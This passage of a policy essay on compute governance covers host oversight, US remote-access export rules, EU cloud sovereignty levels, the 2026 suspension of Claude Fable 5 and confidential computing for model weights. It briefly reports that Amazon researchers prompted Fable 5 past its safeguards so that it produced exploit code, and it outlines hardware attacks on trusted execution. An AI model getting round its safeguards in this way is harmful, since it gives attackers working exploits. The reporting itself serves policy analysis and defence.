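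The rule never had practical force. BIS announced in 2025 that it wouldn't enforce the rule, and formally rescinded it in November 2026 with a new one that requires licences for chips, servers, and related software and technology. The US therefore appears to have no export licence specifically for model weights.

The November rule deals with rented chips. Companies with headquarters in China couldn't lawfully buy the most advanced US chips, but it seemed they could rent time on them in other countries. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how demand rose in Southeast Asia, where companies built data centres to serve Chinese customers. As Heim and colleagues had warned, customers moved to places with lighter rules.

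BIS had earlier advised that its export rules didn't cover renting out computing power, because the host ships nothing to the user. The Remote Access Security Act would change that by letting BIS require licences for remote use of controlled technology, and it passed the House of Representatives by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act to Limit Adversaries' Remote Access* (2026). The Office of Senator Dave McCormick's *Senators McCormick and Wyden Introduces Remote Access Security Act* (2025) announced a companion bill in December 2025. NDTV Profit's *Nvidia's New 50% China Rule* reported that the Senate still hadn't passed the legislation in mid-November. If the Senate doesn't act before this Congress ends in early January 2027, supporters will have to reintroduce the bill.

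The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) acted without the bill, announcing an interim final rule in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). An interim final rule takes effect while the agency is still collecting comments. This one came into force on 19 November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), and comments are open until 19 January 2027.

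The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that an exporter needs a licence if it knows its chips are going to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that gives a company based in China or another listed country more computing power than a set limit. The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. For an H100 that is about 990 × 16, or 15,800, so the limit is equal to roughly 760 of these chips. It applies to the combined total of linked data centres, and it covers chips already installed if the operator later starts serving such a customer.

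This rule applies know-your-customer checks through the chip sale. BIS expects the exporter to obtain and keep records of how the data centre checks its customers, including who owns them. If the data centre can't or won't provide enough information, the exporter has to resolve the problem before shipping. NDTV Profit reported that Nvidia has gone further and will no longer sell AI chips to buyers that rent more than half of their chips to Chinese companies.

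The new rule may not survive a challenge in court. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had urged Congress to pass the Remote Access Security Act, apparently believing it needed new powers. Yet BIS now says its rules have barred renting advanced AI chips to Chinese companies since 2023. A company fighting a penalty would surely ask why BIS wanted a law to forbid something it had already forbidden. In the agency's favour, the rule sets conditions on the use of exported chips, which are physical goods that BIS has long controlled.

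Very little of the four-role scheme has therefore become US law. Foreign data centres have a strong reason to check whether their customers are Chinese, and may have to turn some away. The rule doesn't require them to check whether a customer is training a dangerous model or securing its weights properly, and it gives American hosts no general duty to oversee American developers.

### Objections and replies

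Critics of oversight by hosts worry that governments would use it to spy. The US and China both have laws that can compel companies to help their intelligence services, and Heim and colleagues accept that foreign customers might avoid hosts subject to such laws. They reply that the scheme would cover a small number of corporations and rely mainly on information such as chip numbers and hours. A host could report only when it had reasonable grounds to suspect a violation. Because private individuals don't rent as many as 40,000 chips, this largely answers the worry about spying on them.

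The scheme deals less well with commercial secrecy. The size and date of a training run can reveal a developer's plans, and some of the largest hosts build competing models. Hosts already have this information about their customers, but the scheme would make them analyse it. The authors suggest adding confidential computing, which would let a customer prove a particular fact about its work without revealing the rest, but they acknowledge that nobody had fully tested such proofs in commercial use.

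A developer could also try to stay under a reporting threshold by splitting its work among hosts. Heim and colleagues reply that this would be hard for a really large model. If the threshold is 10²⁶ operations and the next generation of models needs 10²⁷, the developer would have to find more than ten hosts with enough chips and accept the delays of training across all of them. Hosts could also monitor the rate of use, which would expose a customer that stayed under the threshold by training for only a few weeks at each host.

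This reply works less well near the threshold, since three hosts would be enough to hide a run of 2 × 10²⁶ operations. It also doesn't work for running a finished model. Copies don't need to communicate, so a customer with the weights could put one copy at each of ten hosts and lose almost nothing. Hosts could catch this by sharing customer information, but according to the paper, that raises problems of secrecy and competition law.

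Some dangerous models may be too small for this kind of oversight to matter. In their essay on governing compute, Heim and colleagues give the example of AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins better than people can. Its developers trained it with less than 10²³ operations, under a thousandth of the threshold. Better algorithms and chips also keep reducing the computing power needed for a given ability. Heim and colleagues argue that the most capable models will still come from a few companies with enormous clusters, as long as more computing power keeps producing better models. They concede that controls on computing power may be the wrong tool for small specialised models. A threshold low enough to catch those models would also catch many harmless ones of the same size.

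The essay also treats concentrated power as a serious danger. Officials who control access to computing could abuse it, and companies could capture the regulator. Compliance costs might also drive small hosts out of the market and strengthen the largest providers. The essay proposes limits on what regulators may demand, along with court review, whistleblower protection and public reports. More speculatively, it suggests giving several parties a share in a cryptographic "start switch", so that none could approve a risky training run alone.

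Those safeguards mostly restrain governments. They would give less protection to a developer whose host closed its account under the terms of service. A developer with several hosts could move its weights and keep operating, but the proposal depends on few hosts being large enough to take them.

### When the overseer owns part of the developer

On 22 April 2026 Anthropic filed a brief in its case against the US Department of War, which had designated the company a supply-chain risk. Court rules required Anthropic to name any publicly held company that owned 10% or more of its stock. Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) lists Google LLC, a subsidiary of Alphabet, and Amazon Web Services, a subsidiary of Amazon.com. Both also host Anthropic's models. The disclosure doesn't specify the exact size of either stake or whether the shares carry voting rights.

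Suppose the four-role scheme were in force, and Amazon's records showed that Anthropic had begun a large training run without notifying the government. Reporting the run might delay the model. Amazon's shares in Anthropic could then lose value, its cluster might earn less rent, and it would have to wait to offer the new model on Bedrock. Google would face similar losses but might also gain, because it makes the competing Gemini models. A regulator would therefore have some reason to doubt both Amazon's silence and an accusation from Google. These conflicts of interest don't show that either company has behaved badly.

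In 2024, Heim and colleagues warned of "unusually strong incentives to collude on false reporting", naming the ties between Anthropic and Amazon and between OpenAI and Microsoft. Their proposed remedies include outside scrutiny of the hosts, whistleblower schemes, operating licences that depend on following the rules, and using competition law to limit the closest partnerships.

These remedies would make the scheme more trustworthy but also more expensive, since the government would need its own inspectors to check the hosts. The inspectors could compare a host's bills, power use and network records with the developer's account of a training run, and to deceive them the two companies would have to falsify their records consistently. It would be harder to find a host with no interest in the result. Few companies can house the largest models, which makes oversight through them practical but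 leaves a developer with few independent hosts to choose from.

### Servers with no outside host

A company that runs a model on its own machines has no outside provider to keep records on it or cut off its access. For very large data centres, Heim and colleagues would treat the owner as its own provider, so that a technology giant couldn't escape the rules by calling its computing "internal". But the owner would then be reporting on itself, which is the weakness the scheme is meant to correct. They acknowledge this and suggest direct inspections, protection for whistleblowers and, eventually, mathematical proofs of computing use that a regulator could check from outside. A register of chip sales could at least show who owned a large cluster.

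Most on-premise servers are far too small for the scheme to cover. The 2023 executive order required owners to report clusters capable of more than 10²⁰ operations a second, which takes about 100,000 H100s. A hospital or bank with a ten-chip server would have one ten-thousandth of that. Heim and colleagues want to leave small users alone, which seems reasonable for ordinary models. But if the server held one of the most capable models, the number of chips would be a poor guide to the harm that a thief or malicious employee could do with the weights.

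A government that wanted to oversee such a server would have to give the duties to someone else. It could require the developer to inspect the site before delivering the weights, or require the customer to keep records and accept visits. Where the supplier still manages the system, as Google does to some extent with Gemini on customers' premises, the supplier could take over part of the host's role. None of these parties would be in quite the same position as a commercial host, which is separate from the developer and can switch the machines off.

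Export rules can affect some of these servers by restricting chip sales. Under the November 2026 rule, a Brazilian bank that wants advanced US chips for its own premises may have to wait until the seller gets a licence. But the licence doesn't let anyone see which model the bank later runs on the chips.

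## The case for running models on one's own premises

People who want to hold the running copy of a model themselves worry mainly that someone else could cut off their access. The hosting provider, the model's developer, or a government with power over either company could use the ability to cut off dangerous customers against harmless ones. People who want their own copy also want to keep their prompts private, decide when the model changes, and settle disputes under their own country's law.

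European politicians call this "sovereignty". Nolan's *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (2026) reports that officials use "sovereign AI" to mean that a country controls the models, computing infrastructure and data it relies on. Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, said in June 2026 that Europe "cannot afford to depend on others" for the technology behind its hospitals and energy grids. Reinier van Lanschot, a Dutch member of the European Parliament, said of Europe's critical systems that "someone else can switch it off" (Matheson, *European Parliament Presents Draft Report On The Cloud And AI Development Act*, 2026).

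Industry groups and researchers make similar arguments. The president of the European AI Forum, an industry body, said of AI that "those who do not control it will be controlled by it". EGDF, which represents European game developers, wrote that an "abrupt loss of AI tooling" can halt production at small studios (EGDF, 2026). The Canadian AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio told Fortune that no country should be able to use AI to dominate others.

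Many of these people would accept a model in a European company's data centre, and few are asking for every organisation to run its own server. Using a European data centre would give Europe more control, but a hospital renting the service could still lose access if the company closed its account. To remove that risk, the hospital would need its own machine and staff who could run it.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

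Advocates most often cite the suspension of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. On 12 June, three days after Anthropic released the model, the US government ordered the company to stop all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards for selected cyber-defence partners. The order also covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 on 1 July.

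Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the cause was that Amazon researchers had found a way to prompt Fable 5 past its safeguards, so that it identified software vulnerabilities and, in one case, wrote code showing how to exploit one. *Europe Tackles Tech Sovereignty*, from the US think tank GMF, adds that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, alerted senior officials. So Amazon, as a host, did report on a developer that it partly owns, but because of its researchers' experiments rather than anything in its hosting records.

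The seriousness of the problem is disputed. Anthropic tested other models, including weaker ones of its own, and found that all of them could produce the same exploit demonstration. It complied with the order but argued that such a narrow finding shouldn't lead to the recall of a commercial model. Most of the public evidence comes from Anthropic, which had a commercial reason to downplay the problem, and the government gave no details of its concern in its letter.

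The order's legal basis is also unclear. The European AI Forum complained that US officials hadn't disclosed it. According to it-daily's *After Claude Fable 5 Ban*, the order used export category 4E091, which the AI Diffusion Rule had introduced. If so, the government relied on part of a rule it had said it wouldn't enforce.

In France, the former prime minister Édouard Philippe and the presidential candidate Bruno Retailleau both said others could now cut off a country that depended on their technology. A paper on the website of the Conseil de l'IA et du numérique, a French advisory council, argued that the US was treating large language models as strategic assets and making access to them conditional. An article published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, disagreed, calling the episode probably a security challenge in need of governance and certainly not Europe's "kill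 switch". The order applied to foreigners everywhere, and Anthropic's other models kept working. But European customers lost a product overnight because of a decision by a government that doesn't answer to them.

A copy of Fable 5 on a French hospital's own server could have kept running if the hospital's staff administered the server and it didn't need a key from Anthropic. If the server needed Anthropic's key at each restart, the model would have stopped working at the next restart. Even if the model kept running, the hospital's use of it might not have been lawful. The order barred access by foreign nationals, so Anthropic would presumably have had to tell the hospital to stop.

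Hospitals are also unlikely to have had such a copy. None of the arrangements described earlier puts Claude on a customer's premises, and Fable 5 was only three days old. A cautious hospital with its own server would probably have been running an older model, and customers of Anthropic's hosted service could also go back to one during the suspension.

American companies might have gained more than foreign ones from holding their own copies of the weights. An employer usually knows its staff's nationalities, so it could have limited access to US citizens and kept using the model. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised AI developers and their customers to consider whether they need internal controls for checking nationality.

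### OpenAI's decision to cut off Cursor

Suppliers can also withdraw a model for commercial reasons. Cursor, an AI coding tool, offers models from several developers. In June 2026, SpaceX agreed to buy the company behind Cursor for $60 billion, and it completed the purchase in August, as Shah and Kalia reported for Reuters. SpaceX also owns xAI, which competes with OpenAI.

On 28 August, OpenAI announced that it would end its contract with Cursor and proposed 12 November as the shutoff date (*Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX*, 2026). The contract let OpenAI cancel within a limited time after a change of ownership. OpenAI said it couldn't be confident that SpaceX would keep to its terms, because companies owned by Elon Musk had broken contracts before. It also refused to give Cursor future models, including Astra. IDC's *OpenAI’s Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle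 for Agentic Coding* (2026) points to a competitive benefit for OpenAI, which sells a rival coding tool, Codex.

Cursor's users had 76 days to prepare, whereas Fable 5's users lost access within hours. The decision also affected Cursor's users less than Cursor itself. IDC notes that developers could keep using supported OpenAI models in Cursor through their own API keys, the credentials for a direct OpenAI account.

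If Cursor had held a copy of OpenAI's weights on its own machines, OpenAI couldn't have switched that copy off remotely, but it could still have ended the licence. The files would still have worked, but a large company with customers and investors would be unlikely to run its main product on a model it had no right to use. OpenAI would also have had good reason to refuse to hand over the weights, or to demand them back if a competitor bought Cursor. Cursor could have relied more safely on one of OpenAI's openly published models, since OpenAI can't recall the copies, but it would have had to do without OpenAI's best models.

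### Private data and a disputed email account

People feared foreign access to their data before they feared losing AI models. On 10 June 2025, a French Senate inquiry into public procurement questioned two Microsoft France witnesses listed in the Senate's *Convocation* (2025): Anton Carniaux, director of public and legal affairs, and Pierre Lagarde, technical director for the public sector. PPC Land reports that Carniaux was under oath. When the inquiry asked whether he could guarantee that French citizens' data would never go to US authorities without explicit French authorisation, he said he could not, according to it-daily's *Microsoft*. ActuIA reports that Microsoft's representatives said the company provides data if compelled to.

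So Microsoft accepts that a valid US order, usually said to fall under the US CLOUD Act, could override a customer's wish to keep data in France, even if the data is in a European data centre. Carniaux's answer described what Microsoft might have to do, and is not evidence that US authorities had obtained French citizens' data.

A French Senate inquiry found that the state had not done enough to protect public data from the technology giants. A later Senate report described foreign cloud providers as a risk to the sovereignty of hosted data. But the committee behind that report narrowed the bill it was examining, partly because some local authorities might struggle with the cost and the technical work.

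The second dispute is over the email account of the International Criminal Court's chief prosecutor, whom the Trump administration sanctioned. Tech Times' *EU Tech Sovereignty Laws Target Amazon, Microsoft, Google Cloud* (2026) states as fact that Microsoft then cancelled the account, and that European policymakers cited this as proof of how quickly an American company can switch off a service. The article is a weak source for the episode because it dates the sanctions to 2026 instead of February 2025 and describes the French Senate hearing as a court hearing. Microsoft has denied that it ever stopped or suspended its services to the court, which could be true even if the prosecutor lost his own account. It remains disputed who disconnected him and whether Microsoft left the court any choice.

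Microsoft could not have closed the account remotely if the court's own staff had run the email server, though the sanctions might still have stopped American companies from supplying updates or repairs for the server. If a French ministry ran an AI model on its own server, with no outside administrator, Microsoft would have no prompts to hand over.

Privacy is the most dependable advantage of on-premise AI because the customer benefits from it every day, not only in a crisis. Cooley lists it as a principal attraction of open-weight models (those whose weights are published), which a company can run entirely in an environment it controls. Hosted services, meanwhile, have asked for more data. Anthropic's 30-day data retention rule for Fable 5 helps it catch attempts to get around its safeguards, but the company admitted that the rule "carries real costs for us with customers". A customer running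 its own copy would have to monitor for misuse itself or go without monitoring.

### Control over versions

Organisations that test a model before relying on it don't want it to change without warning. A hospital may have checked a model on hundreds of old cases, and an update could make some of those results out of date. If the hospital holds the model's files and controls the server, it can keep the old version until it has tested the new one.

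When Fable 5 returned, Anthropic had added a stricter classifier, a smaller AI system that blocks dangerous requests. It stops the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time, but it also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging. Anthropic sends blocked requests to Claude Opus 4.8, an older model. A company that had tested its coding software with Fable 5 on 11 June might have found in July that Opus was answering some of the same requests.

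This example also shows that having the weights isn't enough to keep a model's behaviour from changing. Anthropic described a change to the classifier and didn't mention any change to Fable 5's weights. To keep the service the same, a customer would need the classifier, the settings and the serving software as well as the weights. The customer would also keep their flaws, including the gap that Amazon's researchers found, until it installed an update.

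### Putting the machine under domestic law

A government can enforce its rules more easily on machines within its borders. Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins argue in *Compute North vs. Compute South* that a state can write laws for computing infrastructure abroad but will find them hard to enforce, and that other states may object. An inspector in Paris can visit a server in Lyon far more easily than one in Virginia.

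They also counted the cloud regions where six large American and Chinese companies offered AI chips in October 2023. Of the 101 regions, 49 were in China or the United States and 11 were in the European Union. Most countries had no public cloud region at all. The count is three years old and doesn't include the number of chips in each region, but it explains why governments without large data centres feel exposed.

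Storing data within its borders gives a country only partial control over it, as the Microsoft testimony shows. French authorities have power over a data centre in France, but US authorities may also have power over the American company that runs it. Advocates of sovereignty have therefore shifted their focus from where the data is to who owns the provider.

### The European Union's four levels

The European Commission's *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026) would turn these concerns into rules for public bodies that buy cloud services. The Commission proposed it on 3 June 2026, nine days before the suspension of Fable 5. According to the Commission, three non-EU companies control over 70% of the European cloud market. The law would divide cloud services into four "assurance levels", each adding to the requirements of the one below.

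The table combines the Commission's text with summaries in Mondaq's *EU's Data Sovereignty Response To US AI Bans*, ITPro's *The EU is charting a course to digital independence* and the German article *Cloud*. The last column is a rough guide, because the summaries differ on whether it is a share of workloads, data or services.

| Level | Location | Ownership | Operation | Share of public-sector use the Commission expects |
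|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Infrastructure and customer data in the EU | Any | A foreign-controlled provider must guarantee that it doesn't have to report unexploited security flaws to foreign authorities | 70% |
| 2 | Operating staff in the EU as well | Any | A foreign-controlled provider must guarantee continuity, block foreign access to data and avoid exposure to foreign sanctions and trade controls | 20% |
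| 3 | As level 2 | EU-owned and controlled, or from a country the Commission has recognised | Staff must meet citizenship rules | 9% |
| 4 | As level 2 | EU-owned and controlled | The provider must fully control its software supply chain, with no foreign interference | 1% |

Every public body would have to use at least level 1. National governments would assess which activities need more protection, such as those in defence, justice, health or energy. Providers could assess themselves for level 1, but independent auditors would assess them for the higher levels.

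American companies already sell "sovereign" versions of their clouds in Europe. The Commission writes that these don't solve the core problem, because foreign law can still reach or disrupt the service. The Commission could recognise a foreign country for level 3 only if that country had no measures to force a provider to disrupt its service or to hold back state-of-the-art technology. After the order against Fable 5, it is hard to see how the United States would qualify. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, has said that the CLOUD Act makes the stricter levels "difficult to reach", according to Mondaq's *European Commission’s Proposed Cloud Sovereignty Framework Creates New Compliance Tiers*.

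The levels were designed for cloud services and fit AI models less well. Raconteur's *EU Cloud and AI Development Act* notes that the proposal doesn't specify whether the requirements will differ for access to models. A European-owned data centre might therefore qualify for level 3 while running an American model under a licence that the developer could end. A service running an American model could also find level 2 harder to meet than it looks. For example, an American provider offering Fable 5 in June would have struggled to show that it had no exposure to US trade controls.

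The four levels apply to providers selling cloud services to public bodies, so a ministry that ran a model on its own server would seem to fall outside them. Another part of the proposal, closer to the on-premise idea, would create a voluntary federation in which public bodies could share data-centre capacity. The body offering the capacity would have to own the hardware, either directly or through an entity it controls. A small town could then run a model on a machine belonging to a national agency.

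All of this may change before it becomes law. In November 2026 the two members leading the Parliament's work proposed amendments in a draft report. According to techUK's *European Parliament CADA Draft Report Launched by Rapporteurs*, they want private operators in critical sectors to assess whether particular activities need level 2, 3 or 4. Adoption is planned for late 2027, and the rules would apply a year after the law entered into force.

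Some supporters of sovereignty think the proposal is too weak. Nolan reports that the economist Cristina Caffarra called the package "very feeble" and accused the Commission of giving in to pressure from Washington. About 90% of cloud contracts would remain open to all suppliers. The proposal also doesn't restrict who may build the new European data centres, and *Cloud* cites the European Pirate Party's warning that this could strengthen the large American companies.

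### A closed model and an open one on the same server

Much of the argument for on-premise AI depends on which kind of model the customer installs. Suppose a hospital buys two identical servers and runs a supplier's closed model (one with unpublished weights) on the first and an open-weight model on the second. With either model, patients' data can stay in the building and the hospital's staff can shut the server down.

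The difference between the two servers matters when the hospital and the supplier disagree. The closed model's licence can set an end date, limit what the hospital does with the model and let the supplier cancel if the hospital changes owner. If the supplier also keeps the decryption key, it may be able to enforce those terms remotely. The hospital can't have another company repair or adapt the model, because nobody on site can open its files. The hospital has gained privacy and perhaps some time, but it still depends on the supplier.

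The hospital can copy the open-weight model, move it to another machine and hire anyone to maintain it. Its licence may still forbid some uses, and the developer may publish the next version on stricter terms or not at all. But nobody can remotely withdraw the version the hospital already has. The case for the open-weight model is therefore much stronger when the hospital needs continuity and a fixed version.

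The disadvantage of running models on one's own premises may be their quality. Nolan describes France's Mistral as Europe's most credible AI developer but says its models lag behind American ones. Cooley notes that many of the best open-weight models come from outside the United States, including from China, and that governments have begun to consider security reviews of foreign models. A European hospital that avoided American suppliers could end up depending on a Chinese company for new models.

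Sandra Wachter, a professor of technology and regulation at Oxford, doubts that Europe needs to match the strongest American models. She favours smaller models that need less electricity and smaller data centres, and questions the cost of an all-out race if the gap is only a few percentage points. Von der Leyen took a similar position in a September 2026 speech, quoted in German by *Cloud*, saying that Europe needn't develop the most advanced technology to gain the most value from it. This argument is convincing for tasks such as summarising letters or sorting insurance claims, which a smaller model may do well enough, but less so for cyber defence, where an attacker's slightly better model could matter a great deal.

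### Chips and staff

European organizations that own their servers still depend on foreign suppliers for the chips. Mayer Brown's *The Proposed EU Technological Sovereignty Package And European Innovation Act* (2026) reports that the EU makes less than 10% of the world's semiconductors and relies almost entirely on the United States and Asia for the most advanced ones, including AI chips.

A foreign government can stop a hosted AI service in an afternoon, but a ban on chip exports doesn't disable chips that a hospital has already installed. The hospital could keep running its models for years, and the ban would affect it only when it needed spare parts or a larger machine. On-premise AI still depends on foreign chips, but it gives the customer much more time to respond.

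The customer also needs people it trusts to run the server. On an ordinary server, administrators may be able to read the prompts and copy an open-weight model that the customer has adapted to its own records. A bank that moves its data away from a cloud company's staff may give the same access to three of its own employees. If the model is closed, those employees could also copy the developer's weights, which is one reason developers ask for hardware that prevents the customer from reading them.

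The organisations that a sudden withdrawal would hurt most are often the least able to run a model themselves. EGDF notes that most European game developers are very small companies with limited resources, and a studio of eight people is unlikely to have someone who can maintain an AI server. In the documents discussed here, EGDF asks the EU for an impact assessment and progress in trade talks, which would cost its members less than buying hardware.

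For many customers, a second supplier would be cheaper protection. The Commission proposes that public bodies consider using several cloud providers, and Cooley advises companies to plan for changes in a model's availability. During the Fable 5 suspension, a company with a tested alternative from another developer could have switched to it the same evening. But having two American suppliers wouldn't help if a US order covered both. A hospital that had to keep working even then could use hosted models for most tasks and keep a modest open-weight model on its own server as a backup for the essential ones. It would need to test the backup regularly.

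## The case for encryption that shuts out the machine's owner

A developer that installs its model in a customer's building wants the customer to be able to use the model but not copy it. Supporters of confidential computing think hardware can make this possible, even when the customer's staff administer the server. If this worked reliably, developers would have much less reason to care where their weights were stored.

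Chip makers, who sell the hardware for it, have promoted the idea most. Nvidia argues that many security suppliers hadn't realised that data in use might be readable. Intel and AMD make processors with this kind of protection. Among developers, Google relies on it for Gemini on customers' premises. Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind want to limit how many people can access weights on their own authority, by making staff work through secured interfaces.

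Security researchers also support it but think it still needs work. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) drew on more than 20 industry leaders, officials and other experts to rank what the field should do next. It ranked confidential computing for weights, code and data fourth for importance, and a tamper-proof hardware module for storing weights eighth.

### How a protected machine gets the key

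The protection has to cover both the ordinary processor and the graphics chip, or GPU, that does most of a model's arithmetic. Processors had it first. Nvidia extended it to GPUs in 2023 with its Hopper generation, according to *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs* (2024). Suppose a developer wants to run its model on a hospital's server that has both kinds of chip:

1. The developer encrypts the weights and sends the files to the hospital, which can store them on ordinary drives. A key service holds the decryption key.
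2. The hospital starts a protected virtual machine. The processor encrypts this machine's memory with keys that the hospital's own operating system never receives. The GPU checks that its built-in software is genuine and starts in its own protected mode.
3. The hardware computes a short fingerprint of the software it has loaded, which would change if anyone altered the software. It signs the fingerprint with a key that the manufacturer put in the chip. This signed report is the attestation.
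4. The key service checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with a list of values that the developer has approved.
5. If everything matches, the service sends the decryption key into the protected virtual machine.
6. Software inside the virtual machine decrypts the weights and passes them to the GPU over an encrypted link.

The processor and the GPU produce separate attestations. Intel says customers therefore needed two services to check them, and it offers a joint service with Nvidia. In *C8s* (2026), a design for running many protected machines together, the processor is the "trust anchor", and the GPU's attestation forms part of a combined attestation for the whole machine. A false attestation from the processor can therefore undermine the GPU's protection as well.

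Sources disagree on whether the weights stay encrypted in the GPU's memory. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, write that they do. Jain and colleagues write that the GPU holds them unencrypted and restricts who can read them, because decrypting them on every pass through the model would be too slow. This second account fits Asad and Grunseid's finding that the protection hardly slows the GPU's calculations. If Jain and colleagues are right, someone who tapped the GPU's memory directly could read the weights, though this would be difficult because the memory is in the same sealed package as the chip.

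### Nvidia's design for other companies' models

Nvidia has published a design for running a developer's proprietary model on a customer's own machines. It divides control among several parties and withholds something from each. The table shows a simplified version.

| Party | What it controls | What the design keeps from it |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | The weights, the software in the protected virtual machine and the conditions for releasing the key | The customer's infrastructure, stored data and operational logs |
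| Customer | Who may use the model, what data goes in, where answers go and how long records last | Readable weights, their keys and the model's internals |
| Operator of the machines | The hardware, network, storage, updates and power | Readable weights, their keys and the memory of the running model |
| Key service | The list of approved values and the rules for releasing the key | Administration of the machine, by default |
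| User | The prompts and files they submit | The model's internals and administrative controls |

In a hospital, the customer and the operator may be the same organisation. The IT department can replace a drive, restart the server or disconnect it from the network. But a technician who copies the drive will find the weights encrypted, and one who inspects the running virtual machine with ordinary administrative tools will be unable to read its memory. A commercial host would face the same limits, and would lose most of its view of how the model was used.

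The developer can't log in to the hospital's systems to read patients' records, but the hospital still has to trust the developer's software, which handles those records. Nvidia suggests that the two sides agree in advance on signed versions, permitted network connections and logging rules. For sensitive uses, the hospital may also ask for an outside audit or a review of the source code.

### What both sides still have to trust

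An attestation is reliable only if the signing secret in the chip stays private, because anyone who obtained it could sign a false report that looked genuine. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a software-only attack that extracted the root secret of AMD's EPYC Milan processors. Milan is an older generation, but Nvidia lists it among the processors that can host its protected eight-GPU systems. The manufacturer also needs to resist pressure to produce a false report, since it is best placed to do so.

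An attestation identifies the software but can't show that it is safe. If the approved version has a bug that lets a user read its memory, the hardware will still run that version. Nvidia states that its design doesn't protect against vulnerable software inside the boundary, or against a malicious virtual machine supplied by the developer. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), a security study of Nvidia's GPU protection, calls the system proprietary, highly complex and difficult to inspect.

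The key service is also an obvious target. A dishonest administrator there could add a harmful program to the approved list, and the hospital's server would then receive the key while running that program. Nvidia excludes this attack from those its design is meant to stop.

Answers have to leave the protected area to be useful, and the hardware doesn't protect them once they do. The application that receives them might log patients' details in a file that anyone in the IT department can open. A competitor with access to the model could also collect many answers and train an imitation on them.

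### Who can refuse a restart

The decrypted weights stay in memory only while the machine is running. After a power cut, a repair or an update, the protected virtual machine has to send a new attestation and ask for the key again. Whoever runs the key service can refuse by removing one entry from the approved list, without sending any command to the customer's server.

Suppose the developer runs the service and removes the old version's fingerprint to move everyone to a new version of its model. The hospital's copy keeps running until the next power cut and then won't restart, even if the licence is still valid.

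If the hospital ran the key service instead, it could restart the model whenever it liked. It could also approve a program that copied the decrypted weights to a drive, which would defeat the developer's protection. An independent company could run the service, but both the hospital and the developer would then depend on its honesty and on its staying in business. On an air-gapped network, the service has to be on site too, which makes it harder to keep out of the customer's control.

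With confidential computing, the owner can still switch the machine off, as Nvidia notes. The hospital can stop the model at any time and the developer can stop it at the next restart, but neither can run it without the other's cooperation.

### The cost in speed

Few customers would accept the protection if it halved their server's output. Asad and Grunseid measured the loss by running the same models on the same machine with the protection on and then off. The machine had eight of Nvidia's B200 GPUs. With well-configured software, the loss of output was:

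- under 1% for a model on one GPU
- about 1.5% for a model spread over four GPUs
- about 3% for the same model spread over eight
- 10 to 13% for training on eight GPUs

The four-GPU and eight-GPU figures are for MiniMax-M2.7, a model with 229 billion weights. The GPUs calculate at almost full speed with the protection on. The delay comes from communication, because the processor encrypts its instructions to each GPU and the GPUs encrypt what they send to one another. Spreading a model over more GPUs than it needs therefore loses some speed, and training slows the most because the GPUs exchange so much data.

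Bad configuration slows the system far more than the encryption itself does. Each instruction to a GPU takes about 12 millionths of a second longer with the protection on. In one artificial test, the processor sent about 181 instructions for every step of text generation, and the protection made each step 2.4 times as long. When the software recorded the whole step in advance and sent it as one instruction, the protection made the step only 4% longer. Asad and Grunseid found that standard serving software can lose 30 to 40% of its speed for avoidable reasons like this. A hospital that switched the protection on without adjusting its software might conclude that it was much too slow.

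The two authors work for Confidential.ai, a confidential-computing company, so they have a commercial interest in reporting small losses. But they publish their settings, and they note that Nvidia, which also has an interest, reports losses of a few per cent too. Jain and colleagues cite earlier work that found delays of about 10 to 20 per cent, and say that most models in use still run without the protection. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) reviews studies that found data transfer between processor and GPU to be an important source of delay on the older H100. One of those studies found that swapping models took longer with the protection on, which would matter to a customer that keeps several models but has room in memory for only one.

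The largest models may not fit in one server. A server with eight B200s, each with 183 gigabytes of usable memory, has 8 × 183 = 1,464 gigabytes. The trillion-weight model from the earlier example fits at one byte per weight, but at two bytes it would need at least two such servers, and Asad and Grunseid didn't measure traffic between servers. Jain and colleagues point out that the hardware's encryption doesn't extend over the ordinary network between racks, and that one unprotected machine in the group is enough to expose the model. The largest single protected unit they list is Nvidia's Vera Rubin NVL72, which links a whole rack of GPUs.

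### Attacks with cheap equipment

Chip makers designed these protections mainly against hostile software. Starting in late 2024, university researchers showed how cheaply someone with physical access to a server could get past them. According to SecurityWeek, the BadRAM attack used $10 of equipment against AMD's protection, and the same researchers later built Battering RAM, a $50 device that works against both Intel's and AMD's. KU Leuven, whose researchers worked on Battering RAM with the University of Birmingham, says the attacker needs only limited access to the server's motherboard. The forum post *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* describes a third attack, WireTap, which used less than $1,000 of hardware to obtain a key for forging Intel attestations in under 45 minutes.

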